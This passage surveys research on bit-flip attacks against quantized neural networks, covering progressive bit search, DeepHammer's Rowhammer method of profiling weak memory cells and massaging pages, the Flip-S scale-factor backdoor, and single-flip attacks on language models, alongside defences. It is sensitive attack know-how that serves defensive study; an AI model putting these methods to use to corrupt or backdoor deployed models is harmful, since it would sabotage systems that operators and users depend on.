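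These runs confirm that a few well-chosen flips can destroy an 8-bit network, but the number varies considerably. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, the 2019 paper reports a median of 10 flips, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar report an average of 18. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on attacks that aim at chosen classes, reports 28. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) also found that results vary greatly, depending on the network's training and architecture. If a defence raises the count from 10 to 20, the increase may therefore be due to this variation rather than the defence, unless the researchers ran many trials on the same trained network.

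A simpler search also works on small networks. In *NeuroAttack*, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) picked the weight with the largest gradient in the whole network, flipped whichever of its bits reduced accuracy most, and excluded that weight from later rounds. About 30 flips ruined two 8-bit MNIST classifiers that started at 95.5% and 99.1% accuracy, and 4 flips reduced a small CIFAR-10 classifier from 79% to about 10%. Their comparison with random flips is less informative than the one on ResNet-18 because it does not show what 30 random flips would do. They increased the share of altered weights in steps of about 5 percentage points, so even the lowest setting changed more than 100,000 weights in the larger MNIST network.

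### Why so few flips are enough

Rakin and colleagues attribute the damage to errors from early layers growing as they pass through later ones. They tested this on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 by allowing flips in only one layer at a time. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. When they allowed flips anywhere, 9 of the 15 flips needed were in the first six layers.

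The explanation fits VGG16 better than the ResNets, where the flips were spread fairly evenly over the layers. The researchers caution that the explanation may be too simple to hold for every architecture. Javaheripi and Koushanfar found that in their ResNet-20 runs, the flips most often hit layers 1 and 7, and that even the most heavily attacked layer received no more than about five flips on average.

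Javaheripi and Koushanfar used this concentration to detect the attack. They computed short fingerprints of the weights in the layers they judged most sensitive and compared them with stored copies while the network was running. Fingerprinting one to five layers, depending on the network, was enough to detect every attack without false alarms. However, the attack they tested was not designed to avoid the checked layers. An attacker who knows which layers are checked could restrict the search to the others, and the VGG16 experiment shows that a single unprotected layer can be enough for the attack to succeed.

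Rakin and colleagues tried to train a network to withstand flips. For each batch, they used their own search to choose one bit, then trained the network to perform well both with and without that bit flipped. This did not make the network more robust. They attribute this to the number of bits, because after a network has learned to tolerate some flips, millions of others remain for the search to try.

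### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs the network's architecture and its exact quantized weights, because both the gradients and the choice of bits depend on them. They can then run the whole search on a private copy and alter the victim's memory only after the list of bits is complete. The search takes little computation: Javaheripi and Koushanfar count 21 layers with weights in ResNet-18, so a 13-flip attack takes 13 gradient computations and 273 trials, each on a single batch of pictures.

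The attacker also needs a batch of pictures of the kind the network classifies. In tests on ResNet-18 with batches of 16 to 256 pictures, the attack worked at every size, and larger batches were not consistently better. The pictures need no labels, because Rakin and colleagues use the unaltered network's own outputs as the correct answers. Pictures may still be hard to get for a network that works on private data such as medical scans. Some later searches need no pictures, including those in *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025).

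Finally, the attacker must be able to flip every bit on the list in the required direction. The search does not account for this constraint, and the 2019 experiments were simulations. DeepHammer, a physical attack on real memory, followed in 2020.

### T-BFA: aiming at chosen classes

*T-BFA* kept the search and changed its objective. Instead of raising the loss for the correct answers, the attacker lowers the loss for a wrong answer of their choice. The harmful direction of each flip is therefore reversed, and the cross-layer step picks the lowest loss instead of the highest. The first version sends every picture to one target class. The second sends the pictures of one source class to the target class and ignores what happens to the rest. The third, called stealthy, also tries to keep the other classes correct by adding a second term:

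stealthy loss = loss(source pictures, target class) + loss(other pictures, correct classes)

In the main ImageNet example, the stealthy version made an 8-bit ResNet-18 classify every test picture of a hen as a goose. It took 27 flips on average, and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 59%. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three trials and 25 test pictures of hens, and the number of flips varied widely between trials. An operator who monitors accuracy could also notice the drop of ten percentage points.

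The version that sends every picture to one class also destroys overall accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it needs fewer flips than the original attack. It took about 5 flips on ResNet-20, compared with 28 for the untargeted search in the same paper. On VGG-11 it took about 3, whereas Javaheripi and Koushanfar needed 90 with the untargeted search on their own copy of that network. A high count in an untargeted attack may therefore reflect a poor choice of objective more than a network that is hard to attack. On ImageNet, however, sending every picture to one class took about 33 flips on ResNet-18, more than the 13 of the original attack. The experiments also used smaller batches and a stricter stopping rule, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

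More than 90% of the flips in this version fell in the last layer, where the untargeted attack on VGG16 had done little damage. This is probably because the last layer computes the class scores directly, so altering a few weights there can raise one class's score for almost every picture. When the researchers repeated the attacks with the whole last layer protected from flips, all three versions still succeeded, with fewer than 30 additional flips.

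## 2020: carrying out the attack in real memory

Progressive bit search chooses bits without checking whether Rowhammer can flip them in a real memory chip, where only some cells are weak enough to flip. Yao, Rakin and Fan added this check in *DeepHammer* (2020) and carried out the attack on a working computer. They describe it as the first hardware-based attack on quantized networks.

Most earlier Rowhammer attacks needed only one flip or a few. Attacking an 8-bit network takes more, since 99% of single flips caused no visible loss of accuracy in the DeepHammer researchers' first tests. They also cite an earlier attack that could take days to flip a single bit in a victim's memory. A chain of twenty flips would be impractical at that speed, so much of the work on DeepHammer went into saving time.

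### From a bit in a file to a cell in a chip

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 KB each. One page holds 4,096 eight-bit weights, or 32,768 bits. ResNet-20, with 270,000 weights, fills about 66 pages, and VGG-16, with 138 million, fills about 33,700. The system can put a page almost anywhere in physical memory, but the order of the bits within the page stays the same. An attacker can therefore flip a weight bit at position 5,000 of its page only if the page lies where the cell at position 5,000 is weak and flips in the direction the attacker needs.

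To find the weak cells, the attacker hammers their own program's memory and records which bits change. This flip profile lists each weak cell's page, its position within the page, the direction it flips and how reliably it flips. The profile is valid only for that memory module, because even modules from the same manufacturer have weak cells in different places.

Yao and colleagues used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and 4 GB modules of DDR3, a memory generation that predates TRR. Profiling a module took about five hours for each of its 16 banks and found 35,000 to 47,000 weak cells per bank, or about 600,000 in total. If these cells are spread evenly, each of the 32,768 bit positions in a page has about 18 weak cells somewhere in the module. Roughly half will flip in the required direction, so a typical weight bit has about nine places where the attacker could flip it.

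### A search limited to flippable bits

DeepHammer's search repeats two steps for every flip. The first step, gradient-based ranking, tests candidate bits much as progressive bit search does, but it can take several from each layer instead of one. It then lists the candidates with the most harmful first.

The second step, the flip-aware search, goes down this list and compares each candidate with the flip profile. Suppose flipping bit A would reduce accuracy to 70% and flipping bit B would reduce it to 75%. A is at position 1,207 of its page and has to change from 0 to 1. If all the weak cells at position 1,207 flip only from 1 to 0, the search skips A. If B has a matching cell, the search adds B to the chain and reserves that cell's page for it. It then recomputes the gradients with B flipped and looks for the next bit. The search ends once the flips in the chain together reduce accuracy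 to the level of guessing.

The search also gives priority to bits that have many matching cells, because their pages are easier to place. It chooses at most one bit to flip in each page of weights, although the most harmful bits are often close enough together to share a page. Yao and colleagues expect that allowing several flips per page would make the attack more efficient. Finding one chain takes about two minutes, and the same network can have many chains, so an attacker who cannot place the pages for one can try another.

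### Placing the pages and flipping only the chosen bits

Next, in a step called memory massaging, the attacker places each targeted page of weights in the memory page that contains its matching cell. The attacker's program first occupies a large block of memory, about 12% of the total in these tests, to control suitable pages and the rows around them. It then frees the pages where the weights should go and has the operating system load the weight file. Because the system tends to reuse recently freed memory first, the weights land in those pages. The program can then release most of its remaining memory to become less conspicuous.

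The attacker's program only has permission to read the weight file. Hammering the neighbouring rows changes the copy in memory, but the file on disk stays correct, so restarting the machine and reloading the file repairs the network.

The hammering has to flip the chosen bits and no others. Yao and colleagues found that extra flips made the attack less damaging, probably because the search chooses each flip to work with the earlier ones and an unplanned flip may counteract them. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in the rows next to it, so the researchers chose that data to keep the other weak cells from flipping.

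Restarting the computer can also make the flip profile out of date. Memory controllers scramble data before storing it, using a random value chosen at start-up. After a restart, a cell that used to flip from 1 to 0 may flip from 0 to 1 instead. The weak cells stay in the same places, so the attacker only has to recheck the flip direction of the cells that matter for the chain. This takes minutes, while a full profile takes hours.

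### Results on 12 networks

Yao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, all with 8-bit weights. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in 10 classes, and Google Speech Commands contains spoken words in 12 classes. The table gives the smallest number of flips the search found for each network.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
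|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 0.65 million | 90.20% | 10.00% | 3 |
| Speech Commands | VGG-11 | 132 million | 96.36% | 3.43% | 5 |
| Speech Commands | VGG-13 | 133 million | 96.38% | 3.25% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 90.70% | 10.92% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 61 million | 84.40% | 10.46% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 132 million | 89.40% | 10.27% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 138 million | 93.24% | 10.82% | 13 |
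| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 57.00% | 0.16% | 18 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 2.1 million | 72.01% | 0.19% | 2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 69.52% | 0.19% | 24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 21 million | 72.78% | 0.18% | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23 million | 75.56% | 0.17% | 23 |

These accuracies come from the search, which assumes that every bit in the chain flips. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paper also describes live attacks with three chains. Hammering took 66 seconds for the chain of 13 flips, 82 seconds for 18 and 96 seconds for 20, or about five seconds per flip. Accuracy fell to between 10.7% and 10.9% in all three attacks. For the other networks, the paper reports only times, and every attack finished within ten minutes, even when the researchers had to recheck the flip profile. The times exclude the original profiling, which at five hours per bank would take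 more than three days for a whole module.

The attacked networks gave almost every input the same answer. Yao and colleagues could choose this answer by computing gradients on pictures from a single class. In a test on ResNet-20, 18 flips made the network assign 99.63% of all test pictures to the chosen class. Giving almost every input the same answer may explain why accuracy on the speech data fell below the 8.33% expected from guessing among twelve classes, since some classes may make up less than a twelfth of the test data.

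More than 70% of the flips in the three VGG-16 chains went from 1 to 0, whereas all the harmful flips whose direction Hong and colleagues reported for full-precision networks went from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues attribute the 1-to-0 majority to the search concentrating on nonzero weights, since most weights in a typical network are zero. The positions they list suggest another reason. Nearly nine in ten of these flips fall on the same bit of their byte, most likely the sign bit. Changing an 8-bit weight's sign bit from 1 to 0 turns a small negative weight into a large positive one, and ReLU lets large positive values through.

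### What the hardware constraint costs

The paper directly compares the search with and without the flip profile for only one network, ResNet-20. Destroying its accuracy took 20 flips when the search could choose any bit and 21 when the profile restricted the choice. The restriction added only one flip because the test memory had so many weak cells.

The 2019 paper on progressive bit search reported much lower counts for networks of the same design, with medians of 10 flips for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 13 for ResNet-18. The hardware can account for only one of the extra flips on ResNet-20, because the unrestricted search already needed 20. The rest must come from differences in the trained network or the search. DeepHammer needed 24 flips on ResNet-18, but the DeepHammer paper gives no unrestricted count for that network, so the effect of the hardware is unclear.

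To simulate memory that is harder to flip, Yao and colleagues randomly kept 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the cells in the flip profile and repeated the search on the four CIFAR-10 networks. The attack still destroyed AlexNet and VGG-11 at every level. It destroyed VGG-16 at 10% and 1%, but not at 0.1%. It left ResNet-20 with an accuracy of 15.75% at the 1% level and failed at 0.1%.

At the 0.1% level, only about 600 weak cells remain, so at least 98% of the positions in a page have no weak cell anywhere in the module. However, each remaining cell can match one bit in every page of the network, so larger networks have more bits at usable positions. ResNet-20 has 66 pages, so at most about 40,000 of its 2.2 million bits are at a usable position, compared with up to 20 million bits in VGG-16. The number of flips needed to destroy a network's accuracy also matters, which may be why VGG-16 withstood the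 attack at this level while AlexNet and VGG-11, which need only a few flips, did not.

The researchers also tried hammering from one side of a row instead of both, which is easier to arrange but produced only 3,344 usable flips. The attack then needed 7 flips instead of 5 on AlexNet and 6 instead of 3 on VGG-11, and it failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

### What the attack assumes

DeepHammer assumes a white-box attacker who has a batch of test data and runs an unprivileged program on the victim's machine. Yao and colleagues also assume an up-to-date operating system that isolates programs from one another.

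The attacker must also be able to open the victim's weight file for reading, so that both programs share one copy in memory. This is plausible when several services on one machine load the same published network. It is less plausible when each customer has a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the file, unless the host deduplicates memory, as Hong and colleagues assumed.

DeepHammer, as Yao and colleagues built it, depends on memory without effective ECC, because it flips one bit per page and SECDED would correct each of these isolated flips. They do not list the absence of ECC among their assumptions, and note only that earlier attacks had produced flips despite ECC.

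The researchers also tested two defences in the network itself. Doubling the width of ResNet-20 helped somewhat, since 30 flips reduced its accuracy only to 14.19%. Protecting the most harmful bits did not help. They ran the search on VGG-16, excluded the bits it had found and ran it again. After ten rounds, the search still found new bits that were about as damaging. The researchers suggest keeping the first and last layers in the processor's cache, where flips in DRAM cannot affect them, but the later *T-BFA* attacks succeeded even with the whole last layer protected.

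### Rowhammer on newer processor memory

Memory makers introduced TRR with DDR4, the generation after the DDR3 memory in DeepHammer's test machine. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a paper on hammering memory through a computer's external ports, explains that TRR makes simple one-sided or two-sided hammering ineffective on DDR4. DeepHammer used two-sided hammering, so it would not work on DDR4 without changes.

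More elaborate hammering has since overcome this obstacle. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. The DDR3 module used in DeepHammer had about 150,000 per gigabyte, and the search still worked on most networks with a tenth of those. TRR therefore makes hammering DDR4 harder, but an attacker may still find enough usable cells.

DDR5 resisted for longer. *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, reports that the first successful attempt, ZenHammer, flipped bits on only one of ten modules. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) then worked out how the newer TRR operates. They found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay synchronised with the memory's refreshes for much longer. Their method stays synchronised for long enough, and SecurityWeek reports that it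 worked on 15 SK Hynix modules and gave the attacker full control of a computer in less than two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team tested only SK Hynix modules and a single AMD platform, so the result does not show how easily other DDR5 systems can be attacked.

Phoenix showed that an attacker can flip bits in DDR5 memory, but its goal was to take control of the machine. To destroy an 8-bit network with DeepHammer's method, an attacker must flip between 2 and 24 specific bits and place a separate memory page for each one. An attacker with full control of the machine doesn't need this method, because they can overwrite the weights.

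ECC is a more serious obstacle, though its strength depends on the kind. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, called on-die ECC, but the ETH Zurich group behind Phoenix told The Hacker News (2025) that it does not stop Rowhammer. Servers usually add separate ECC in the memory controller. This is not a complete defence either, since Lin and colleagues cite successful exploits on DDR3 and DDR4 modules with ECC. According to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026), attackers can bypass ECC with carefully chosen groups of flips, but the search for suitable cells triggers errors that the system can detect.

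With server ECC, DeepHammer would also have to find several weak cells in the same block for each target, in a combination that ECC fails to repair or flag. The extra flips could alter weights that the attacker had not chosen, and Yao and colleagues found that unplanned flips weaken the attack. Exploits that take over a machine can succeed with far fewer corrupted values, so their success against ECC does not imply that an attacker could flip a whole chain of weight bits.

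According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, current DDR5 systems still lack the optional defence that counts every row's activations, though Google expects upcoming memory to support it. Google also thinks memory encryption does little against Rowhammer unless the system checks the decrypted data for tampering. Encryption might still hinder DeepHammer, because the attack depends on exact changes to the weights and a flip in encrypted data changes them unpredictably.

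Manufacturers have meanwhile changed how existing memory refreshes itself. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from late October, describes new AMD firmware that switches some desktop boards to a different refresh mode by default to protect DDR5 against Rowhammer. The change can slow memory and make manually tuned systems unstable. Users can return to the old mode, but they lose the added protection. Antipov also reports that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident.

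## How number format changes the damage

An operator who cannot replace the memory chips can still choose the number format for a network's weights. Hong and colleagues' tests on a small MNIST network suggested that low precision is a strong defence, but progressive bit search then destroyed the accuracy of 8-bit and 4-bit networks with a few chosen flips. Later researchers studied binary weights more closely, and by 2024 they were also examining the numbers that quantization adds or leaves unchanged, such as scale factors and biases.

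Low precision limits how much an attacker can change any one weight. It protects the whole network much less, because a flip in a number that many weights share can do as much harm as an exponent flip in a floating-point weight.

### How far one flip can move a weight

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its group. The same is true of a 4-bit weight, because flipping the sign bit changes it by 8 steps and the largest weight is 7 steps from zero. Using 4 bits instead of 8 therefore does not reduce the largest possible change.

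The harm depends more on how large this change is relative to typical weights, because they make up the rest of each sum. The table compares the two for a layer whose largest weight is 1.27 and whose typical weight is 0.05. In the binary version, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05.

| Format | Largest change from one flip in a typical weight | Change divided by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 or BF16 | about 1.7 × 10^37 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
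| INT8, scale 0.01 | 1.28 | about 26 |
| INT4, scale 0.18 | 1.45 | about 29 |
| Binary | 0.10 | 2 |

This helps explain why storing weights in fewer bits gave no consistent protection when Rakin and colleagues tested it in 2019. A 4-bit format can have a tighter limit if each small group of weights has its own scale factor, because most groups don't contain the layer's largest weight, but the attacker then has many more scale factors to choose from.

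Flipping a binary weight only reverses its sign, so it never becomes larger in magnitude than the other weights in the layer. If a neuron adds 500 products of equal size, reversing one of them changes the sum by 0.4% of its largest possible value. An attacker can still look for weights with unusually large inputs, but has to flip many more of them.

### Binary and clustered weights

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) tests two defences based on this idea. The first trains the network with binary weights. The second, piece-wise clustering, keeps several bits per weight but makes the weights gather around two values.

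*ZeBRA* (2021), a paper on attacks that need no real data, explains how clustering works. Progressive bit search tends to choose flips that turn small weights into large ones, such as changing a 0 to a value at the end of the integer range. Clustering adds one penalty to the training loss for each layer's positive weights and another for its negative weights. Weights normally form a single peak around zero, but training with these penalties produces two peaks, one on each side of zero.

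For example, suppose a layer's positive weights cluster near 0.4 and its largest weight is 0.5. The scale factor is then about 0.0039, and 8-bit quantization stores 0.4 as 102. Flipping the sign bit gives 102 − 128 = −26, or about −0.10. This changes the weight by 0.50, about 1.3 times its original size, compared with 26 times in the INT8 row of the table. A sign-bit flip would also change a weight near zero by 0.50. The network tolerates such errors better because its ordinary weights are now almost as large as the change, so the error is smaller relative to the other terms in the sum.

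He et al. report that these defences multiplied the number of flips needed to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% by 19.3 for ResNet-20 and by 480.1 for VGG-11. Both figures are for the untargeted progressive bit search, which needed unusually many flips even on an undefended VGG-11.

The defences reduce accuracy somewhat even when nobody attacks. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), clustering reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. Binary weights lowered the accuracy of Hong and colleagues' small MNIST network by less than one percentage point. Networks lose more accuracy when the values passing between layers are also binary, though designers can recover part of the loss by widening the layers.

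The protection is also weaker against other attacks. Rakin and colleagues later tried to make networks misclassify pictures of one class as another while keeping the remaining classes correct. This took about twice as many flips against clustered weights and about five times as many against binary ones, and the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time with at most tens of flips. These factors do not contradict the 19.3 and 480.1, because the attack had a different goal from destroying accuracy. However, sending every picture to one class had destroyed accuracy on CIFAR-10 with far fewer flips than the untargeted search, so those larger factors probably overstate the protection against an attacker who chooses a better objective.

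*Versatile Weight Attack* also tested networks of twice the usual width, and every attack it compared needed more flips against them. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that widening an FP32 network barely changed the share of vulnerable parameters. The number format can explain both results, because an enlarged FP32 weight outweighs any number of ordinary terms in a neuron's sum, while the error in a quantized weight is bounded and matters less when the neuron adds more terms. Clustering increased the number of flips needed more than doubling the width did, but the paper's own attack still succeeded every time against both.

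### Scale factors, biases and normalization parameters

A quantized network also stores values that the limit on integer weights does not cover. To examine them, Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, compiled a small 8-bit MNIST classifier for a commercial AMD-Xilinx accelerator, flipped every bit of the model file one at a time, and ran each altered copy on the device. They edited the file in software, so the experiment shows what the flips do on real hardware but not how an attacker would cause them.

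Only 0.33% of the bits in the region that holds weights and biases caused a severe loss of accuracy, which Gongye and Fei define as a relative drop of at least 0.2. Those bits were in the biases of the output layer, where no later layer can reduce the error. Flipping one of the top two bits of such a bias lowered accuracy from 93.12% to as little as 46.28%.

Flips in scale factors did more damage. The sum of a layer's products of 8-bit values can need up to 32 bits, so the accelerator divides it by a scale factor to bring it back into the 8-bit range for the next layer. In one example, the scale factor was the integer 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 6. Dividing by 6 makes every result about 22 times larger, so most results exceed the 8-bit range and the accelerator replaces them with the highest or lowest value in that range. Gongye and Fei found that the information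 carried by the layer's output fell from 4.9 bits per value to 2.0, and the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Gongye and Fei repeated the test on 8-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which had ImageNet accuracies of 72.2% and 77.3%. The scale factors were again 8-bit integers, and the researchers flipped the top bit of one layer's scale factor at a time. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance. Layers near the input were usually more sensitive. In ResNet-18, every second layer was less sensitive than its neighbours, which they attribute partly to shortcut connections.

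Storing scale factors as integers does not solve the problem, because although a flip changes a scale factor by at most 128, the layer applies that factor to all its outputs. An attacker who could reach the scale factors would need one flip, while the progressive bit search used by Rakin and colleagues needs several. The counts are not directly comparable, because Rakin and colleagues attacked a differently quantized ResNet-18.

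Software for ordinary processors often keeps scale factors in FP32. Gongye and Fei tested the same MNIST classifier in TorchScript, a format for running models built with the PyTorch library. TorchScript stores scale factors alongside the weights. They found that 1.37% of the bits in the stored numbers were harmful, and they attribute the higher share to the scale factors and their accompanying offsets. Flips in the exponents of the scale factors were particularly damaging. Flips in the output biases did less damage than on the accelerator.

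Language models have another group of unprotected numbers, the normalization parameters in their layers, which rescale the values that pass through. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) explains that bitsandbytes, a common quantization library, leaves these parameters and the biases in 16-bit floating point because they take up so little memory. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes a defence for 8-bit weights in language models but excludes scale factors and normalization parameters from its protection.

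### One scale factor for 32 weights

Some low-precision formats restrict the scale factor to a power of two and store only its exponent. Suppose 32 four-bit integer weights share such a scale factor, and eight bits hold its exponent with the same offset of 127 as in FP32:

scale factor = 2^(stored exponent − 127)

weight = stored integer × scale factor

If the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001, the scale factor is 2^−6, or about 0.0156. Flipping its top bit adds 128 to the exponent, which becomes 249, and the scale factor becomes 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36. The table compares this with flipping the sign bit of a single weight, for four of the 32 weights:

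| Stored integer | Weight before | After flipping this weight's sign bit | After flipping the scale factor's top bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.078 | 1.6 × 10^37 |
| −5 | −0.078 | 0.047 | −2.7 × 10^37 |
| 7 | 0.109 | −0.016 | 3.7 × 10^37 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |

A sign-bit flip changes one weight by 0.125. Flipping the highest bit of the scale factor multiplies all 32 weights by 2^128, so only weights that are exactly zero keep their value. Flipping the second-highest bit reduces the exponent by 64 and makes all 32 weights practically zero. This does less damage, because large networks can usually lose 32 weights without much effect.

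Low precision reduces the number of dangerous bits. The 4-bit group of 32 weights occupies 136 bits, and only the top bit of the scale factor can enlarge weights this much. In BF16, the same weights would occupy 512 bits, including 32 top exponent bits. A random flip is therefore about nine times less likely to hit such a bit in the 4-bit group. But an attacker who can choose the bit benefits from the shared scale factor, because one flip enlarges many weights.

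### An attack on the scale factors of vision transformers

*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Flip-S, an attack that exploits this effect by searching for critical bits in the scale factors instead of only in the weights. Flip-S targets quantized vision transformers, which classify images by dividing them into patches and processing the patches much as a language model processes words.

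Flip-S inserts a backdoor and does not aim to destroy accuracy. The attacker prepares a pattern, and the altered network misclassifies images that contain it. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five architectures at two quantization levels, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 50 flips, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model, while earlier methods typically stayed below 80%. Flip-S matched or exceeded the best earlier method's success rate with 8 to 20 times fewer flips.

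The search also keeps the flips at least 4 KB apart. Earlier attacks on these networks needed flips closer together, which Wang and colleagues consider infeasible with Rowhammer. DeepHammer was similarly limited to one bit flip per 4 KB memory page.

An attacker who only wants to ruin the network has an easier task, because the attack does not have to preserve its answers on ordinary pictures. Destroying a vision transformer may therefore take fewer than 50 flips. The comparison with earlier backdoor attacks still shows that adding scale factors to the search can greatly reduce the number of flips.

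Protecting scale factors takes little memory when each layer has only one. For groups of 32 four-bit weights, the scale factors make up about 6% of the stored bits, so a second copy of them would take more memory. Liu and Chen warn that existing defences, including those that protect the most critical bits, are insufficient against attacks on scale factors.

### Language models in different formats

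Guo and colleagues compared BF16 and INT8 in the same seven language models, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, which has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on SST-2, where the model classifies sentences as positive or negative. Each format therefore had 14 tests. They counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell below that of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2.

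Guo and colleagues attacked the INT8 models in two ways. In the first, the search could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights. In the second, it could also flip bits in the biases and normalization parameters that bitsandbytes had left in BF16. They consider the second more realistic because a deployed model contains both kinds of numbers.

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared INT8 with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The table gives its flip counts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The two studies had different goals, so their columns are not comparable.

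| Format | One flip enough, in tests by Guo and colleagues | Median number of destructive bits among 100 candidates on MMLU, same study | Flips before a marked loss, in tests by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14 of 14 | 38 | no test |
| FP8 | no test | no test | no test |
| INT8, including BF16 parameters | 14 of 14 | 4 | no test |
| INT8 weights only | 11 of 14 | 2 | 20 |
| INT4 | no test | no test | no test |
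| FP4 | no test | no test | 40 |

In Guo and colleagues' tests, INT8 reduced the number of destructive bits but rarely prevented the attack. When the attack could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three needed between three and seven. When the search also included the BF16 parameters, one flip was enough in every test. For Gemma3-12B on MMLU, none of the single flips tested in the 8-bit weights succeeded, but 22 of 100 candidate flips did when the search included the remaining parameters.

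The comparison probably understates the danger of BF16. To make the attack harder to notice, Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept a parameter within its layer's range. This excludes the huge values that flipping a top exponent bit can produce. They also counted destructive bits only among the search's 100 highest-ranked candidates, so the counts do not give the share among all bits. The accuracy figures are imprecise because each comes from only 100 questions. Before any flip, the INT8 version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 63% on MMLU in one set of runs and 73% in the other.

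Destructive bits appear to be rare in 8-bit weights. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, flipping each weight bit with a probability of 0.03%. The tested layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. In 26 trials, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100. Liu and Chen traced representative failures to individual flips. If single flips caused all 26 failures, only about one in four million flipped bits was destructive. In the traced cases, the flipped weights shared an input that reached about 6, while the inputs around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. This large input multiplied the error, so the limit on the weight helped little.

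Xu and colleagues wanted the model to give wrong answers in fluent language, which is harder than making it produce nonsense. They allowed 50 flips for INT8 and 100 for FP4. With 50 flips, the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 65.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K. Because of this harder goal, the counts of 20 and 40 in the table are not the minimum needed for collapse, but they suggest that the attack needs about twice as many flips on FP4.

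FP4 stores each weight as one of 16 codes, which the bitsandbytes library converts to numbers with a lookup table. Flipping one bit in the code for 0 can change the value to 8, 4, 0.0625 or negative zero, before scaling. The most damaging bit therefore depends on the weight's current value, whereas in INT8 it is always the sign bit. One likely reason attacks need more flips on FP4 is that its weights usually share scale factors in small blocks, which keeps most errors small.

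FP4's extra resistance comes with lower accuracy. Before any attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 74.8% in INT8 and 67.6% in FP4 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On GSM8K, it scored 65.7% in INT8 and 63.4% in FP4. Xu and colleagues flipped bits only in the weights of the model's main layers, not in the scale factors, so the comparison does not show whether FP4 is safer overall.

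Neither study covers FP8 or INT4, but arithmetic suggests what to expect. A common version of FP8 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a largest value of 448. If the scale factor maps the largest weight to 448, no flip can produce a larger number. However, one code, with either sign, means "not a number" (NaN), and seven of the format's 127 magnitudes are a single flip away from it. If a flip turns a weight into NaN, every sum that includes that weight also becomes NaN. INT4 has no such code, and a single flip changes a weight by at most 8 steps. In both formats, bit flips can still corrupt the scale factors.

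### Why some results disagree

Some studies appear to contradict each other because they allow different flips. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 sign bits in an FP32 version of Qwen-1.8B, and accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 94%. Almalky and colleagues concluded that language models are relatively tolerant of such attacks. On the same model and test, Guo and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with one flip because their search could choose bits other than sign bits.

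A sign-bit flip changes a floating-point weight by only twice its magnitude but changes any INT8 weight by 128 quantization steps, so resistance to sign-bit flips in FP32 is not evidence of resistance in INT8.

Guo and colleagues also ran their own version of progressive bit search on the FP32 model. Without a limit on the size of the altered weights, the search stopped after four flips, with accuracy at 73%, because the numbers became too large to compute the loss. With the limit, 13 flips reduced accuracy to 1%. The 73% figure reflects a failure of the search, so it isn't evidence that FP32 resists the attack.

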